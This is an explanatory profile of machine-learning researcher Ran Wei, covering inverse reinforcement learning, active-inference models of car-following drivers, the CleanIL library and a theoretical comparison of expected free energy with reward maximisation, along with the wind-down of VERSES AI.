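# Ran Wei: from model-based reinforcement learning at Texas A&M to active inference at VERSES AI

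## Who Ran Wei is, and the ideas needed to follow the work

Ran Wei is a machine-learning researcher who studies how people and artificial agents make decisions, and how an observer can infer someone's goals from their actions. Wei's June 2023 doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University was on models of human drivers. By August 2024, Wei had joined the research lab of VERSES AI, a Vancouver company that hoped to build AI based on active inference, a framework from neuroscience.

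Most research on artificial decision-makers starts from reward. Somebody writes a rule that scores outcomes, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Advocates of active inference do without the score, at least officially. Their agent has expectations about what it will observe, and it acts to fulfil them and to find out what it doesn't yet know. Wei has studied how much of this difference is real and how much is vocabulary. Throughout the papers and essays, Wei also asks where an agent's goal comes from and what happens when the goal, or the agent's model of the world, is wrong. Researchers using either approach have to answer these questions.

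Wei was already publishing on active inference as a doctoral student in 2022 and was still writing about reinforcement learning in 2026, so the dates don't support describing the career as a switch from reinforcement learning to active inference.

### From Texas A&M to VERSES

The fullest public record of Wei's doctoral years is Safe-D's archived page for the project *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*. Safe-D was a transport research centre with funding from the US Department of Transportation. Alfredo Garcia of Texas A&M led the project, which ran from January 2022 to June 2023 on $150,000. The team used active inference to build a model of how people follow the car in front, for use in developing and testing automated vehicles. The project's products include Wei's dissertation, *Learning representations of cognitive dynamics and decision making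 in human drivers*.

The entry doesn't list a department, supervisor or committee. Garcia and Anthony McDonald, who was at the University of Wisconsin by 2023, both co-wrote all four of the Wei papers on the list, but co-authorship doesn't prove supervision. Garcia is the more obvious guess for supervisor, having also led the project.

Three of those papers model drivers with active inference, and the fourth infers goals from behaviour. Garcia's list of the group's publications, in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, shows the reward-based half of Wei's training more clearly. Garcia, Siliang Zeng, Chenliang Li and Mingyi Hong published several papers in 2022 and 2023 on recovering rewards from demonstrations, one with Wei as first author. In 2024 and 2025 the same four, with other colleagues, turned to learning rewards for large language models. Wei is not an author of those papers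 but has written essays on the subject.

The date of Wei's move to VERSES has to be inferred from the affiliations on papers. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists Wei at Texas A&M in September 2023. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024), a single-author comparison of active inference with reward maximisation, lists the VERSES Research Lab in August 2024. Authors often keep the address of the place where they did the work, so Wei may have moved before September 2023. The safer interval runs from the dissertation in June 2023 to August 2024.

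At VERSES, Wei returned to driving research with "Navigation under uncertainty", a paper on predicting the movements of pedestrians hidden from a vehicle's view. Wei is the first of its thirteen authors, and VERSES wrote it in collaboration with Volvo Cars. According to VERSES, existing driving software learns from huge datasets and handles ordinary traffic well, but it does not explicitly represent blocked views, and its training data contains few examples of them. Gabriel René, then the company's chief executive, told The Robot Report that this gap was holding back the whole self-driving industry. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a study of hidden pedestrians by other researchers that also uses active inference, cites both the Volvo paper and Wei's earlier car-following research.

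### What VERSES was, and what became of it

VERSES AI describes itself as a cognitive computing company. Its main product, Genius, is software for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty in particular business domains. René founded the company with Dan Mapes. Its chief scientist was Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the free energy principle, from which active inference derives.

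On its research pages, VERSES argued that nearly all recent successes in machine learning depend on backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network by tracing its errors backwards through the layers. It said that systems trained this way need a lot of data, cope badly with noise and give no good measure of their own uncertainty. VERSES proposed instead to build agents that work by Bayesian inference. These agents would hold explicit probabilities about the world, revise them as evidence arrived, and act partly to reduce their own uncertainty. The company also described four levels of intelligence, from "sentient" to "shared", with artificial general intelligence at the second level. That part is closer to a manifesto than a research plan. The VERSES Research Lab described itself more soberly, as an international centre for statistical physics, complexity science and the study of human and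 artificial intelligence.

The lab did produce working systems. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple games from raw pixels within 10,000 steps of play. The agent has no neural network. It needed less experience than the deep reinforcement learning systems in the comparison and used about a tenth of the parameters of standard models. This is decent evidence that explicit Bayesian models can learn quickly in worlds made up of a few colliding objects. It is much weaker evidence about messier worlds, and VERSES had said its flagship project was aimed at large-scale problems.

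VERSES cut staff in November 2025 while arranging new financing, and announced another restructuring of its workforce on 16 January 2026. In February both founders resigned and VERSES appointed David Scott as interim chief executive. On 18 June 2026, VERSES announced that it would end its AI research and development. Scott cited extreme liquidity constraints and four months of failed attempts to raise funds, merge or sell assets. Friston resigned. Hari Thiruvengada, the chief technology officer and one of Wei's co-authors on the Volvo paper, also resigned, after a dispute with the board over matters that included unpaid wages. A day later the Canadian exchange Cboe suspended trading in the shares and opened a 90-day delisting review, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026).

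Wei's name does not appear in the June announcement. Wei may have left before or during the earlier rounds of cuts, or stayed until the end. If the company carried out its plan, Wei cannot still be doing AI research there in late 2026. The public record does not show where Wei works now.

### The blog, and the other Ran Wei

Wei also keeps a blog, LatentObservations, which is the best source for Wei's opinions as opposed to results. Wei published seventeen posts there between May 2023 and January 2026. The blog and the code for the 2023 paper on inverse reinforcement learning share the account name ran-weii. The ran-weii code page also features a project called "interactive_inference", which is the name of the driver-modelling software on the Safe-D page. The same person therefore wrote the blog and the papers.

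In July and September 2023, Wei published two posts that tried to make sense of active inference in terms of control and reinforcement learning. This was about a year before the VERSES paper on that subject, and before the first dated sign of Wei having a job at VERSES. None of the nine posts from September 2024 onward has active inference or free energy in its title. Most are about reinforcement learning, imitation or the statistical models underneath them. The latest as of January 2026 is "Branching Reinforcement Learning", dated January 4. The titles don't show what Wei was doing at work, but they suggest that Wei stayed interested in reward-based learning while employed to develop an alternative to it.

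Another researcher named Ran Wei, linked with the University of York, works on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The two are easy to mix up because the Ran Wei of Texas A&M and VERSES also writes about the safety of automated vehicles. The quickest way to tell them apart is by co-author. Garcia, McDonald, Zeng and Hong point to the Texas A&M years, and Alexander Tschantz, Conor Heins and Christopher Buckley to VERSES. Subject matter also helps, since the Wei of this report probably wrote a paper about rewards, driver behaviour or free energy, but probably not one about how to structure or check a safety argument.

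### The basic ideas, with a driver in fog

Picture a driver following another car along a motorway in fog. Nearly every concept in Wei's work has a counterpart in this scene.

An engineer who wanted a computer to drive would write a *reward function*, a rule that defines what the agent, here the driver, should achieve by scoring each action in each situation. It might add a little for every kilometre covered, subtract a little for harsh braking, and subtract an enormous amount for hitting the car in front. The driver's habits are a *policy*, a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, or how likely each action is. One part of that policy might be "ease off whenever the gap drops below three seconds". *Reinforcement learning* is the search for a policy that earns high reward over time.

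A driver also has some idea of what the car will do, such as how far it will travel before stopping if they brake hard on a wet road. An agent's estimate of how its actions change the world is called a *dynamics model*. The agent can use it to predict the result of a manoeuvre before trying it on the road, where a mistake could cause a collision. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a dynamics model from experience and uses it to find a good policy. The policy can only be as good as the model, so if the model's predicted stopping distance is half the true one, tailgating will look safe.

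Now suppose the driver is in fog. She wants to know how far away the other car is and whether it is slowing down, but she can see only two red smudges. The car's true distance and speed are the *hidden state*. Researchers call a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues to the true state a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent's best response is to keep a *belief*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, and to revise it with each new clue.

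For example, suppose the driver first thinks there is a one in ten chance that the car ahead is braking, and then the smudges brighten. If the car is braking, its lights will brighten nine times in ten. If it isn't, they will still seem to brighten one time in ten, because the fog thins in patches. Out of a hundred such moments, the car is braking in ten, and the driver sees the lights brighten in nine of those. It is not braking in the other ninety, and the driver sees them brighten in nine of those too. The car is therefore braking in half of the moments when the lights seem to brighten, so the driver's belief rises from one in ten to one in two. That is still far from certain, but a crash would be so harmful that the driver has good reason to lift off the accelerator.

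A researcher in the back seat could record what the driver does to work out what the driver cares about. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does this by inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. IRL is attractive because nobody has to write the reward down by hand, which is hard to do for something like considerate driving.

It is hard to infer a driver's goals from a recording because behaviour depends on beliefs as well. A driver who stays ten metres behind the car in front may be reckless, knowing the risk and accepting it, or may be careful but wrongly think the brakes are excellent. The recording could look the same in both cases. Wei and colleagues encountered a formal version of this problem, in which an observer cannot tell, without a further assumption, whether a person values an outcome or is too optimistic about reaching it. The distinction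 matters in practice because the reckless driver would need to change priorities, whereas the careful driver would need to find out how well the brakes work. A machine that learned the wrong explanation would also carry the error into situations that the recording never covered.

*Active inference* starts instead from the principle, as Wei summarises it, that one can describe all of an agent's cognitive behaviour as minimising free energy, a measure of how well the agent's internal model fits its surroundings. This describes perception fairly directly. When the smudges brighten, the driver revises the belief about the car ahead, and the model fits better. Action requires an addition to the theory, because a driver must choose between futures that haven't happened yet. To choose, an active inference agent minimises *expected free energy* (EFE), which has two parts.

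One part of the EFE sum favours actions that the agent predicts will lead to observations the designer wants. The designer specifies these with a *preference distribution* instead of a reward function, which gives wanted observations higher probabilities. For example, tail lights at a comfortable distance get a high probability, and tail lights filling the windscreen get a tiny one. The other part favours actions with high *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. Wiping mist off the windscreen doesn't change the gap to the next car, but it will sharpen the driver's belief about that gap, and this counts in the action's favour.

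A reward-maximising driver may well wipe the windscreen too, because seeing clearly leads to better driving and so to more reward, and an agent that plans far enough ahead will take this into account. Wei treats it as well known that the optimal policy in a POMDP already balances gathering information against pursuing reward. Active inference gives information a value of its own, added to the value of getting what the agent prefers, whereas reward maximisation values information only for the reward it brings later. The designer of an active inference agent still has to choose the goal by deciding which observations the agent should prefer. If the designer gives a high probability to seeing tail lights close ahead, for example, the agent will tailgate.

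## Research at Texas A&M: models, rewards and drivers

Wei's doctoral research dealt with mistaken goals and mistaken beliefs about how the world behaves, either of which may lead a driver to tailgate. Wei is the first author of its three main products: a survey of what goes wrong when an agent plans with a learned dynamics model, a method for inferring an expert's goals, and a model of drivers based on active inference. According to Safe-D, Wei was also first author of two papers on drivers in 2022, well before the move to VERSES. Wei is second author, after Johan Engström, of *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), which models adaptive driving as active inference.

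### Why a good predictor can be a bad guide

Researchers usually fit a dynamics model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. This step doesn't use reward. Nathan Lambert, Roberto Calandra and two co-authors named the resulting problem *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The model is trained to predict accurately and the policy to earn reward, and improving one may not improve the other.

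Lambert and Calandra later joined Wei, McDonald and Garcia to survey the remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The survey lists Wei at VERSES, but a footnote credits the work to Texas A&M. Wei and colleagues explain why accuracy looked like a sensible target. A known theorem limits how wrong an agent can be about the reward a policy will earn. The limit depends on the model's average error in the situations the data cover, and on how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. An accurate model is therefore fairly safe for judging small changes to that policy. But the purpose of learning is usually to improve on the old policy by a lot, and in a complicated world a model of limited size may never become accurate, however much data it gets.

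Small errors also compound. An agent looking thirty steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so an error in the first step distorts all the later ones.

Searching for a good policy makes the model's errors more harmful. A planner compares many policies and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so if the model is wrong in many places, the planner will tend to pick a policy whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Suppose a driving model is accurate on straight roads but predicts twice the real grip on wet bends. Its average error is low because wet bends are rare in the data. The planner will still pick a policy that takes them fast, because that saves time, and the car will leave the road.

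Wei and colleagues screened 85 search results, kept 46 papers and sorted the remedies into four classes:

- *Distribution correction* gives more weight to the training data that matter for the current policy, or corrects predicted rewards for the gap between model and world.
- *Control-as-inference* assumes that the agent will behave well, and works out which model and policy would make that most probable.
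- *Value-equivalence* asks the model to predict only how good the next state will be, so that it can ignore anything with no bearing on reward. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi, works this way.
- *Differentiable planning* puts the planner inside the training process and adjusts the model according to how well the resulting plans turn out.

The common principle is to train both the model and the policy for reward in the real environment. The survey's experiments suggest this helps most when the model can't represent everything. Several value-equivalence methods beat ordinary prediction training when researchers shrank the model or added irrelevant inputs. With a large enough network, one of these methods, VaGradM, reached much the same solution as ordinary training.

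The drawback is that the model no longer has to be accurate. In one control-as-inference system, the learned model placed goals closer than they were, which sped up learning because the agent reached them more often in simulation. An engineer who inspects such a model to find out why an agent misbehaved therefore can't treat every false prediction as a fault. Wei and colleagues warn that a badly specified reward is probably harder to find in these agents than in traditional ones.

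### Inferring what an expert wants and believes

The survey took the reward function as given. Inverse reinforcement learning has to recover it from recordings of an expert. The version that Wei and colleagues built on looks for the reward function R that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise over R: the average of Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the expert's action at time t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. π is the best policy for R when randomness also earns a bonus. Because of the bonus, π gives every action some chance and better actions a higher one, so an occasional mistake by the expert doesn't rule out an otherwise good reward function.

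An algorithm can solve this by repeating two steps. It finds the best policy for the current R, then raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the learner did, until the two receive about the same reward. Finding out what the learner would do requires a simulator or the real environment, but *offline* inverse reinforcement learning has only recordings. The usual solution is to fit a dynamics model to the recordings, freeze it, and use it as the simulator. This brings back model exploitation. Earlier researchers penalised the learner for entering situations the data don't cover, but someone has to design the penalty, and it has to identify those situations reliably.

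Wei and colleagues instead treated the dynamics model as the expert's own picture of the world, and inferred it together with the reward, since the expert's choices carry information about both. The objective becomes:

maximise over R and M: the average of log π(a | s) + λ log M(s′ | s, a)

M is the expert's dynamics model and s′ is the state that actually came next. π is now the best policy for R in a world that works as M predicts. The first term favours pairs of R and M that explain what the expert did. The second favours an M that predicts what happened afterwards, and λ sets its weight. In Bayesian terms, the second term is a *prior*, an assumption the researcher makes before looking at the expert's choices. With a large λ, the researcher assumes that the expert understands the environment very well.

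Some assumption of this kind is needed to tell the reckless driver from the mistaken one. Suppose the next state after an action is worth 5 points on average, and γ is 0.9. Under an optimistic model the average might be 7, which adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points to the action's total worth. Subtracting 1.8 from the reward for that action brings the total back to its original value. Wei and colleagues prove that such a correction exists for any alternative dynamics model, and that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

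The paper's main finding is that a strong prior settles this ambiguity and also makes the learner cautious outside the data. Wei and colleagues explain this by rewriting the first term of the objective as the reward the expert earned in the recordings, minus the learner's expected value in M, plus a correction for any difference between M and the real world along the expert's path. When λ is large, M is accurate on that path and the correction nearly vanishes. Training can then improve the objective by raising the reward for what the expert did or by lowering the learner's expected value in M. M can lower that value by predicting bad outcomes, but the prior penalizes false predictions wherever there are recordings, so M can become pessimistic only where there are none. The learner therefore trains in a model where leaving the data goes as badly as possible, and it learns to stay where the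 expert went.

For example, if no recorded driver ever came within five metres of the car in front, M can predict that doing so ends in a crash, and the learner will keep its distance. This caution comes from a lack of evidence, so the learner would also avoid a safe, empty lane if no recorded driver had used it.

The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the learner can do than the expert. With γ at 0.99, the limit multiplies errors in copying the expert's actions by 100 and errors in the dynamics model by nearly 10,000. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the learner doesn't stray too far from situations the expert visits, but it is still a good reason to insist on an accurate model.

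The robust form of the algorithm, RM-IRL, begins by training seven neural networks to predict transitions and keeping the best five as its dynamics model. It then repeats these steps:

1. Improve the learner's policy by practice inside the dynamics model, using the current reward function.
2. Draw segments from the expert's recordings, and run the learner in the model from the same starting points.
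3. Take one small step that raises the reward for the expert's segments and lowers it for the learner's.
4. Take 50 small steps on the dynamics model, so that it predicts worse outcomes for the learner but still fits the recorded transitions. The fit has a weight of 1 and the pessimism a weight of 0.01.

A second algorithm, BM-IRL, follows the joint objective more closely. It simulates the outcomes of both the expert's action and the learner's, and adjusts the model to favour the expert's.

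Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the prior on a five-by-five grid, where an expert walks from the lower left corner to the upper right. They gave BM-IRL 100 recordings of 50 steps each. The true reward has a weight of 1.00 in the goal corner and zero everywhere else. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the algorithm gave the corner 0.43 or 0.41 and put nearly all the remaining weight close by. With a weak prior (λ at 0.001), it gave the corner only 0.21 and scattered the rest more widely. The weak-prior model also predicted diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow. Most of these were towards the goal, which is the false optimism that the theory predicts. The conventional approach, which fits the model first, gave the corner 0.36 and also produced illegal moves, but in random directions.

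The larger tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, the algorithms had ten expert recordings, plus one of three sets of transitions of varying quality for learning the dynamics. This made nine settings, with five training runs in each. Of the four rival algorithms, behaviour cloning (which trains a network to copy the expert's actions) and ValueDICE learn without a dynamics model, while ML-IRL and CLARE are offline methods that use one.

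The two new algorithms beat the others in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. ML-IRL was clearly the best in the ninth, HalfCheetah with the "medium-replay" data. Wei and colleagues think that those data covered so little of the expert's behaviour that training against the worst case became too conservative. They published the scores only as a bar chart, and all the methods did about equally well in most of the Hopper settings.

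These results are decent evidence that the approach doesn't need a separately designed penalty, but they don't show that it works without tuning. According to the appendix, setting the weight on pessimism too low led to severe model exploitation, and the robots needed different simulation lengths. The comparison with behaviour cloning and ValueDICE is also uneven because neither method used the extra transitions. The robot tests kept λ fixed, so only the small grid shows the effect of changing the prior.

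BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings but was less stable, and its performance swung between near-optimal and middling during training. More fundamentally, the robot experts were competent at their tasks, so the tests don't show whether the method can recover the beliefs of someone who is wrong about the world. Wei and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Drivers as active inference agents

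Human drivers have mistaken beliefs, and Wei had been trying to infer them since 2022. *World Model Learning From Demonstrations*, a workshop paper from that year, allowed the driver's model of the world to differ from the real road as long as it explained the recorded behaviour. The resulting agent imitated people in simple traffic, but it sometimes learned a false connection between what it observed and what it should do, and drifted out of its lane. Choosing its inputs to match theories of driver behaviour corrected this.

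Wei, McDonald and colleagues then built the Active Inference Driving Agent (AIDA), presented in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023). Two co-authors, Engström and Matthew O'Kelly, advised on the project from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Wei, Garcia and colleagues published a revised account, *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control*, in an IEEE journal in 2025.

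AIDA observes the gap to the car in front, the relative speed, and how fast that car appears to grow in the driver's view. It uses these observations to form a belief over 20 hidden states, then chooses among 15 levels of acceleration by planning up to three seconds ahead. The algorithm infers both the driver's preferences and the driver's model of the road from recordings. It uses the same kind of accuracy prior as the robust method, for the same reason.

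The recordings came from drones above a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. Wei and colleagues used 70% of the 1,254 trajectories from the dense lanes for training, then tested the agent on the rest and on trajectories from sparser, faster lanes. They compared AIDA with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula with six adjustable numbers, and with two neural networks trained by behaviour cloning, one of which had a memory of earlier observations.

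AIDA predicted a driver's next acceleration more accurately than all three other models in the dense lanes. In the sparse lanes it beat the formula and matched the networks. When the models had to drive a simulated car, where each mistake affects what comes next, the network without memory stayed closest to the human trajectories and AIDA came second. In the dense lanes, every model's typical deviation was between 1.8 and 2.8 metres. Wei and colleagues' claim in the 2025 paper that AIDA outperforms imitation learning is too strong given the simulated driving results.

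Safety was also a weak point. The formula never hit the car in front, but some training runs of AIDA and of both networks did in the dense lanes. AIDA's collision rate there varied a lot from run to run, although its best runs stayed at or below 1%. No model crashed in the sparse lanes.

AIDA's advantage is that an engineer can inspect how it works. Its strongest learned preference was for a gap of 18 metres and no difference in speed, which is plausible for a driver. Wei and colleagues could also trace the cause of a crash. AIDA began to brake correctly, but as the other car loomed larger its belief stopped changing, and it didn't brake hard enough. The recordings contained no crashes, so AIDA had never learned to recognise one developing.

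In the 2023 version, Wei and colleagues tested this diagnosis by replacing the learned dynamics model with simple physics and keeping the learned preferences as a reward function. The new agent avoided every crash in the same scenarios, though it strayed far from the human trajectory more often, probably because the physics left out the unpredictability of the car in front. This suggests that AIDA had a sensible goal and a faulty model of the world. But the model wasn't the only change, because the new agent also used a different planning method and looked only 0.6 seconds ahead. They left the experiment out of the 2025 version, where they say only that editing the model would probably prevent the crash.

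The driver work is weaker evidence for active inference in particular. Wei and colleagues didn't study information-seeking, because car following was too simple to require much of it, and their approximations reduced AIDA's ability to evaluate uncertainty. They mostly tested an interpretable model with explicit beliefs and preferences, which could also use an ordinary reward.

### CleanIL

Wei returned to inverse reinforcement learning in March 2025 with a code library. The motive, according to *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), was that the best imitation methods were scattered across the internet, while good code for ordinary reinforcement learning was plentiful. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) had already released open-source versions of several standard algorithms in *imitation*. The CleanIL announcement calls *imitation* the only well-maintained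 library its authors could find, but says it lacked variety and left out offline and model-based methods.

CleanIL has seven algorithms, each more or less in a single file so that a reader can follow it from start to finish. They range from behaviour cloning to the robust method of 2023, and include the maximum-likelihood method that had been the robust method's strongest rival. The announcement describes three practices used in the code. The first is a *gradient penalty*, which stops a learned function from changing too sharply between similar inputs. The second is careful handling of *terminal states*. An episode can end early, for instance when a robot falls over, and an algorithm that scores the missing steps wrongly may teach the robot to fall or to avoid finishing. The third is compiling the code with PyTorch's torch.compile, which speeds up training. A companion post on LatentObservations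 from the same day covers further implementation tricks.

By 2025, inverse reinforcement learning had uses well beyond simulated robots. The announcement lists tuning Google Maps route recommendations based on the routes people took, valuing ice hockey players who rarely score, and examining what fine-tuning had done to a language model. Several of these applications learn from records of past behaviour, as offline methods must. They show that the approach can be useful at scale, but they don't provide a newer score to compare with the 2023 MuJoCo results.

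The plans for CleanIL also seem to address problems that the doctoral work left open. The first release covers only tasks in which the agent sees the full state, whereas Wei's drivers had to infer it. Most existing methods assume that all the data come from one agent, but the highway recordings mixed drivers who reacted differently to similar situations. Most also return a single reward function even when several would fit the data. *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stricter test of a learned reward, which is to train a new policy from scratch with it, including in a different environment. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had compared the learned reward with the true one only on the small grid. In the robot tests, they scored only the policy learned alongside the reward, which could show that the learner behaved well but not that it had found the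 right reward.

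## At VERSES: comparing active inference with reward maximisation

In July 2023, Wei wrote an introduction to active inference for LatentObservations, motivated by objective mismatch, the problem that an agent's model and policy are optimised for different objectives. If perception and action both minimise free energy, that mismatch might disappear. Wei worked through the equations to find where the agent's goal enters them.

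A 2012 version of active inference was meant to achieve optimal control without a cost function. Its agent predicts what it will observe next and picks the action most likely to make the prediction come true. Wei showed that this works well if the predictions describe what would happen to an agent that already acts optimally, which puts the goal inside the dynamics model. For example, a driver would predict a safe gap, then brake until the gap was safe.

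The modern version, from 2015, puts the goal in the preference distribution, which the designer has a lot of freedom to choose. If the designer reuses the agent's model of the world, the agent will only try to avoid ambiguous observations. A driver in fog might then pull into a brightly lit car park and stay there. Wei concluded that an agent's success at a task depends on whether its designer can specify a good prior, the agent's initial assumptions about future actions and outcomes.

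In a 2024 paper from VERSES, Wei makes this more precise by taking expected free energy (EFE) as given and asking how much reward an agent loses by minimising it. Friston was among those who gave feedback. Wei also published the work at the NeuroAI workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The workshop's *Spotlight Talk 1* was probably Wei's, because its abstract closely matches the paper's, but the NeurIPS page names no speaker.

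### What the agent minimises

The most common formula for the EFE of a sequence of actions a is:

EFE(a) = − E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

E averages over the observations o that the agent predicts if it takes those actions, and P̃ is the preference distribution. Q(s | a) is the agent's belief about the hidden states s before the observation, and Q(s | o, a) is its belief afterwards. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

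In the first term, an observation with a preferred probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with a preferred probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. The second term is the information gain, which the formula subtracts because the agent minimises EFE. Both terms are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, so the agent can combine them. Many advocates see this as a major attraction of EFE.

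To compare this agent with a reward maximiser, Wei defines the preference distribution P̃(o) from a reward function, as proportional to exp(R(o)). One extra point of reward makes an observation about 2.7 times as probable under this distribution. The logarithm of P̃(o) is the reward plus a constant, so minimising EFE is the same as maximising reward plus information gain. The choice between preferences and rewards is then mostly one of notation, and EFE differs from reward maximisation only by including information gain.

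### Three ways to plan

The other difference is in how the agent plans. Researchers often solve a POMDP by treating the agent's belief as if it were the state. This gives a *belief MDP*, in which each action earns the reward the agent expects under its current belief, and then moves it to a new belief. Wei shows that EFE also defines a belief MDP, and uses this to compare three policies:

| Policy | Beliefs it expects to have later | What it maximises |
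|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Updated by future observations | Reward |
| Open-loop | Not updated by future observations | Reward |
| EFE | Not updated by future observations | Reward plus information gain |

In the fog, a Bayes-optimal driver wipes the windscreen because she expects to act on what she will see. An open-loop driver plans as if she will never observe anything again, so she sees no benefit in wiping. The EFE driver makes the same assumption but gets a bonus for learning, so she may wipe anyway. All three update their beliefs once they are on the road, but only the Bayes-optimal driver takes this into account when she plans.

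Active inference has a reputation for curiosity, but its standard agent doesn't foresee using what it learns. Wei's central idea is that the bonus makes up for this.

How well it does so depends on how closely information gain tracks the value of information, which is the extra reward an agent can expect from having the information. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a correct guess earns 1 point. A clue that is right 80% of the time raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8, so the clue is worth 0.3 points. It also reduces the agent's uncertainty from 0.69 nats to 0.50, an information gain of about 0.19 nats.

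For a single decision like this, Wei proves that the value of an observation is at most the largest possible reward times the square root of twice the information gain. Here the limit is 0.62, and the true value is 0.3. An observation that gives the agent almost no information therefore can't be worth much. But an informative observation can still be worthless. For example, a clue about the colour of the boxes' lining could also provide 0.19 nats without helping the agent earn any more reward.

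### What the theorem proves

Wei's main result, Theorem 5.5, limits how much total reward each policy can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal one:

Open-loop loss ≤ A + (C + 1)γRₘₐₓG / (1 − γ)²

EFE loss ≤ A + (C + 1)γRₘₐₓG / (1 − γ)² − (C + 1)G / (1 − γ)

G is the average information gain per step when the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward size, and γ is the discount factor. C caps how much more often the other two policies reach any given situation than the Bayes-optimal policy does. A is a penalty for how much the open-loop agent underrates the Bayes-optimal agent's choices. The two limits differ only in the last term of the second, which is the benefit of the information bonus.

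The theorem needs some strong assumptions. One, about the goal, is that a new observation must on average increase expected reward by more than it reduces the information left to gain. Another is that the EFE agent underrates the Bayes-optimal choices no more than the open-loop agent does. Wei considers the second assumption reasonable because the bonus should make the EFE agent behave more like the optimal one, but a sceptic would want part of this proved rather than assumed.

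The hardest assumption to satisfy is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. A fair coin toss provides only 0.69 nats. A gain of 2 nats requires at least eight possible observations and eight hidden states, and new uncertainty on that scale has to keep arising. Wei points out that in many POMDPs the hidden information runs out after a few steps, and the three policies then behave almost identically.

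Wei gives no numerical example, so the values here are only illustrative. The discount is 0.9, the maximum reward is 1, and C and the information gain take the smallest values the theorem allows, 1 and 2. Leaving out the shared penalty A, the limit is 360 for the open-loop policy and 320 for EFE. But with rewards between −1 and 1, the total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. Neither limit rules anything out in this example.

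Comparing the limits doesn't settle the matter either, because they are upper limits, and the quantity with the lower limit could still be the larger one. The benefit also shrinks as the agent becomes more far-sighted. The bonus reduces the information part of the limit by 11% at a discount factor of 0.9, but by only 1% at 0.99.

Wei acknowledges that the bounds are conservative, and the paper has no experiments to show how the policies perform in practice. Its claim that EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy is best read as an explanation of what the information bonus is for. The analysis assumes that the agent knows how the world works, so it covers badly specified goals but not mistaken dynamics models. In the 2023 introduction, Wei suggested that EFE might make agents robust to errors in their models, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

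### How strongly should the agent want things?

The more useful part of the paper is about setting goals. A designer can multiply the reward by a number λ before turning it into a preference distribution, which makes P̃(o) proportional to exp(λR(o)). Wei shows that the agent then maximises reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would therefore make an EFE agent give much less weight to information gain, although it wouldn't change how a reward maximiser behaves.

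Suppose that the agent loses 0.1 points for looking at the clue about the prize, and that it learns nothing from the guess itself. An ordinary EFE agent gives looking a score of −0.1 + 0.19/λ. With λ = 1 the score is 0.09, so the agent looks. With λ = 10 it is −0.08, so the agent doesn't look, even though the clue would raise its expected reward by 0.3. If the clue were about the lining of the boxes, the agent would be right not to look, but the scores would be the same, so no value of λ gives the right answer in both cases.

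"Sophisticated" EFE, which Friston and others introduced in 2021, handles this better because its agent plans with the beliefs it will have after future observations. The agent foresees the extra 0.3 points and looks at the useful clue whatever λ is. It also ignores the useless clue once λ is above about 1.9. But as Wei notes, this foresight undermines the original case for the information bonus, which was that it made up for the agent's lack of foresight. If the designer cares only about reward and the agent's model is correct, the bonus can't help and may distract the agent.

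In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues had proved that, as λ grows without limit, standard active inference maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not generally beyond that. The sophisticated version does so over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows the rewards and dynamics and infers hidden states exactly. The clue shows why the number of steps matters, because looking at it brings reward only at the next step, when the agent guesses. Wei's analysis adds that a standard agent may do better with a moderate λ, since a very large one removes the bonus that compensates for the agent's short-sightedness.

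A low λ can distract the agent in a more basic way. In an ordinary POMDP, a more certain agent generally does better because it can choose its actions more accurately. But an agent that is already certain has nothing left to learn, so it earns no information bonus. Wei therefore warns that an EFE agent may neglect its task to collect information.

A designer can also go wrong by treating the probabilities in a preference distribution as mere strengths of desire. Suppose an agent can see the true state, and its designer gives a good outcome a preferred probability of 0.7 and a bad one 0.3. One action guarantees the good outcome, while another produces it 70% of the time and the bad one otherwise. The guaranteed outcome has an EFE of 0.36, but the gamble has an EFE of zero because it matches the preferences exactly, so the agent chooses the gamble. A high enough λ reverses the choice by pushing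 the preferred probability of the good outcome towards 1.

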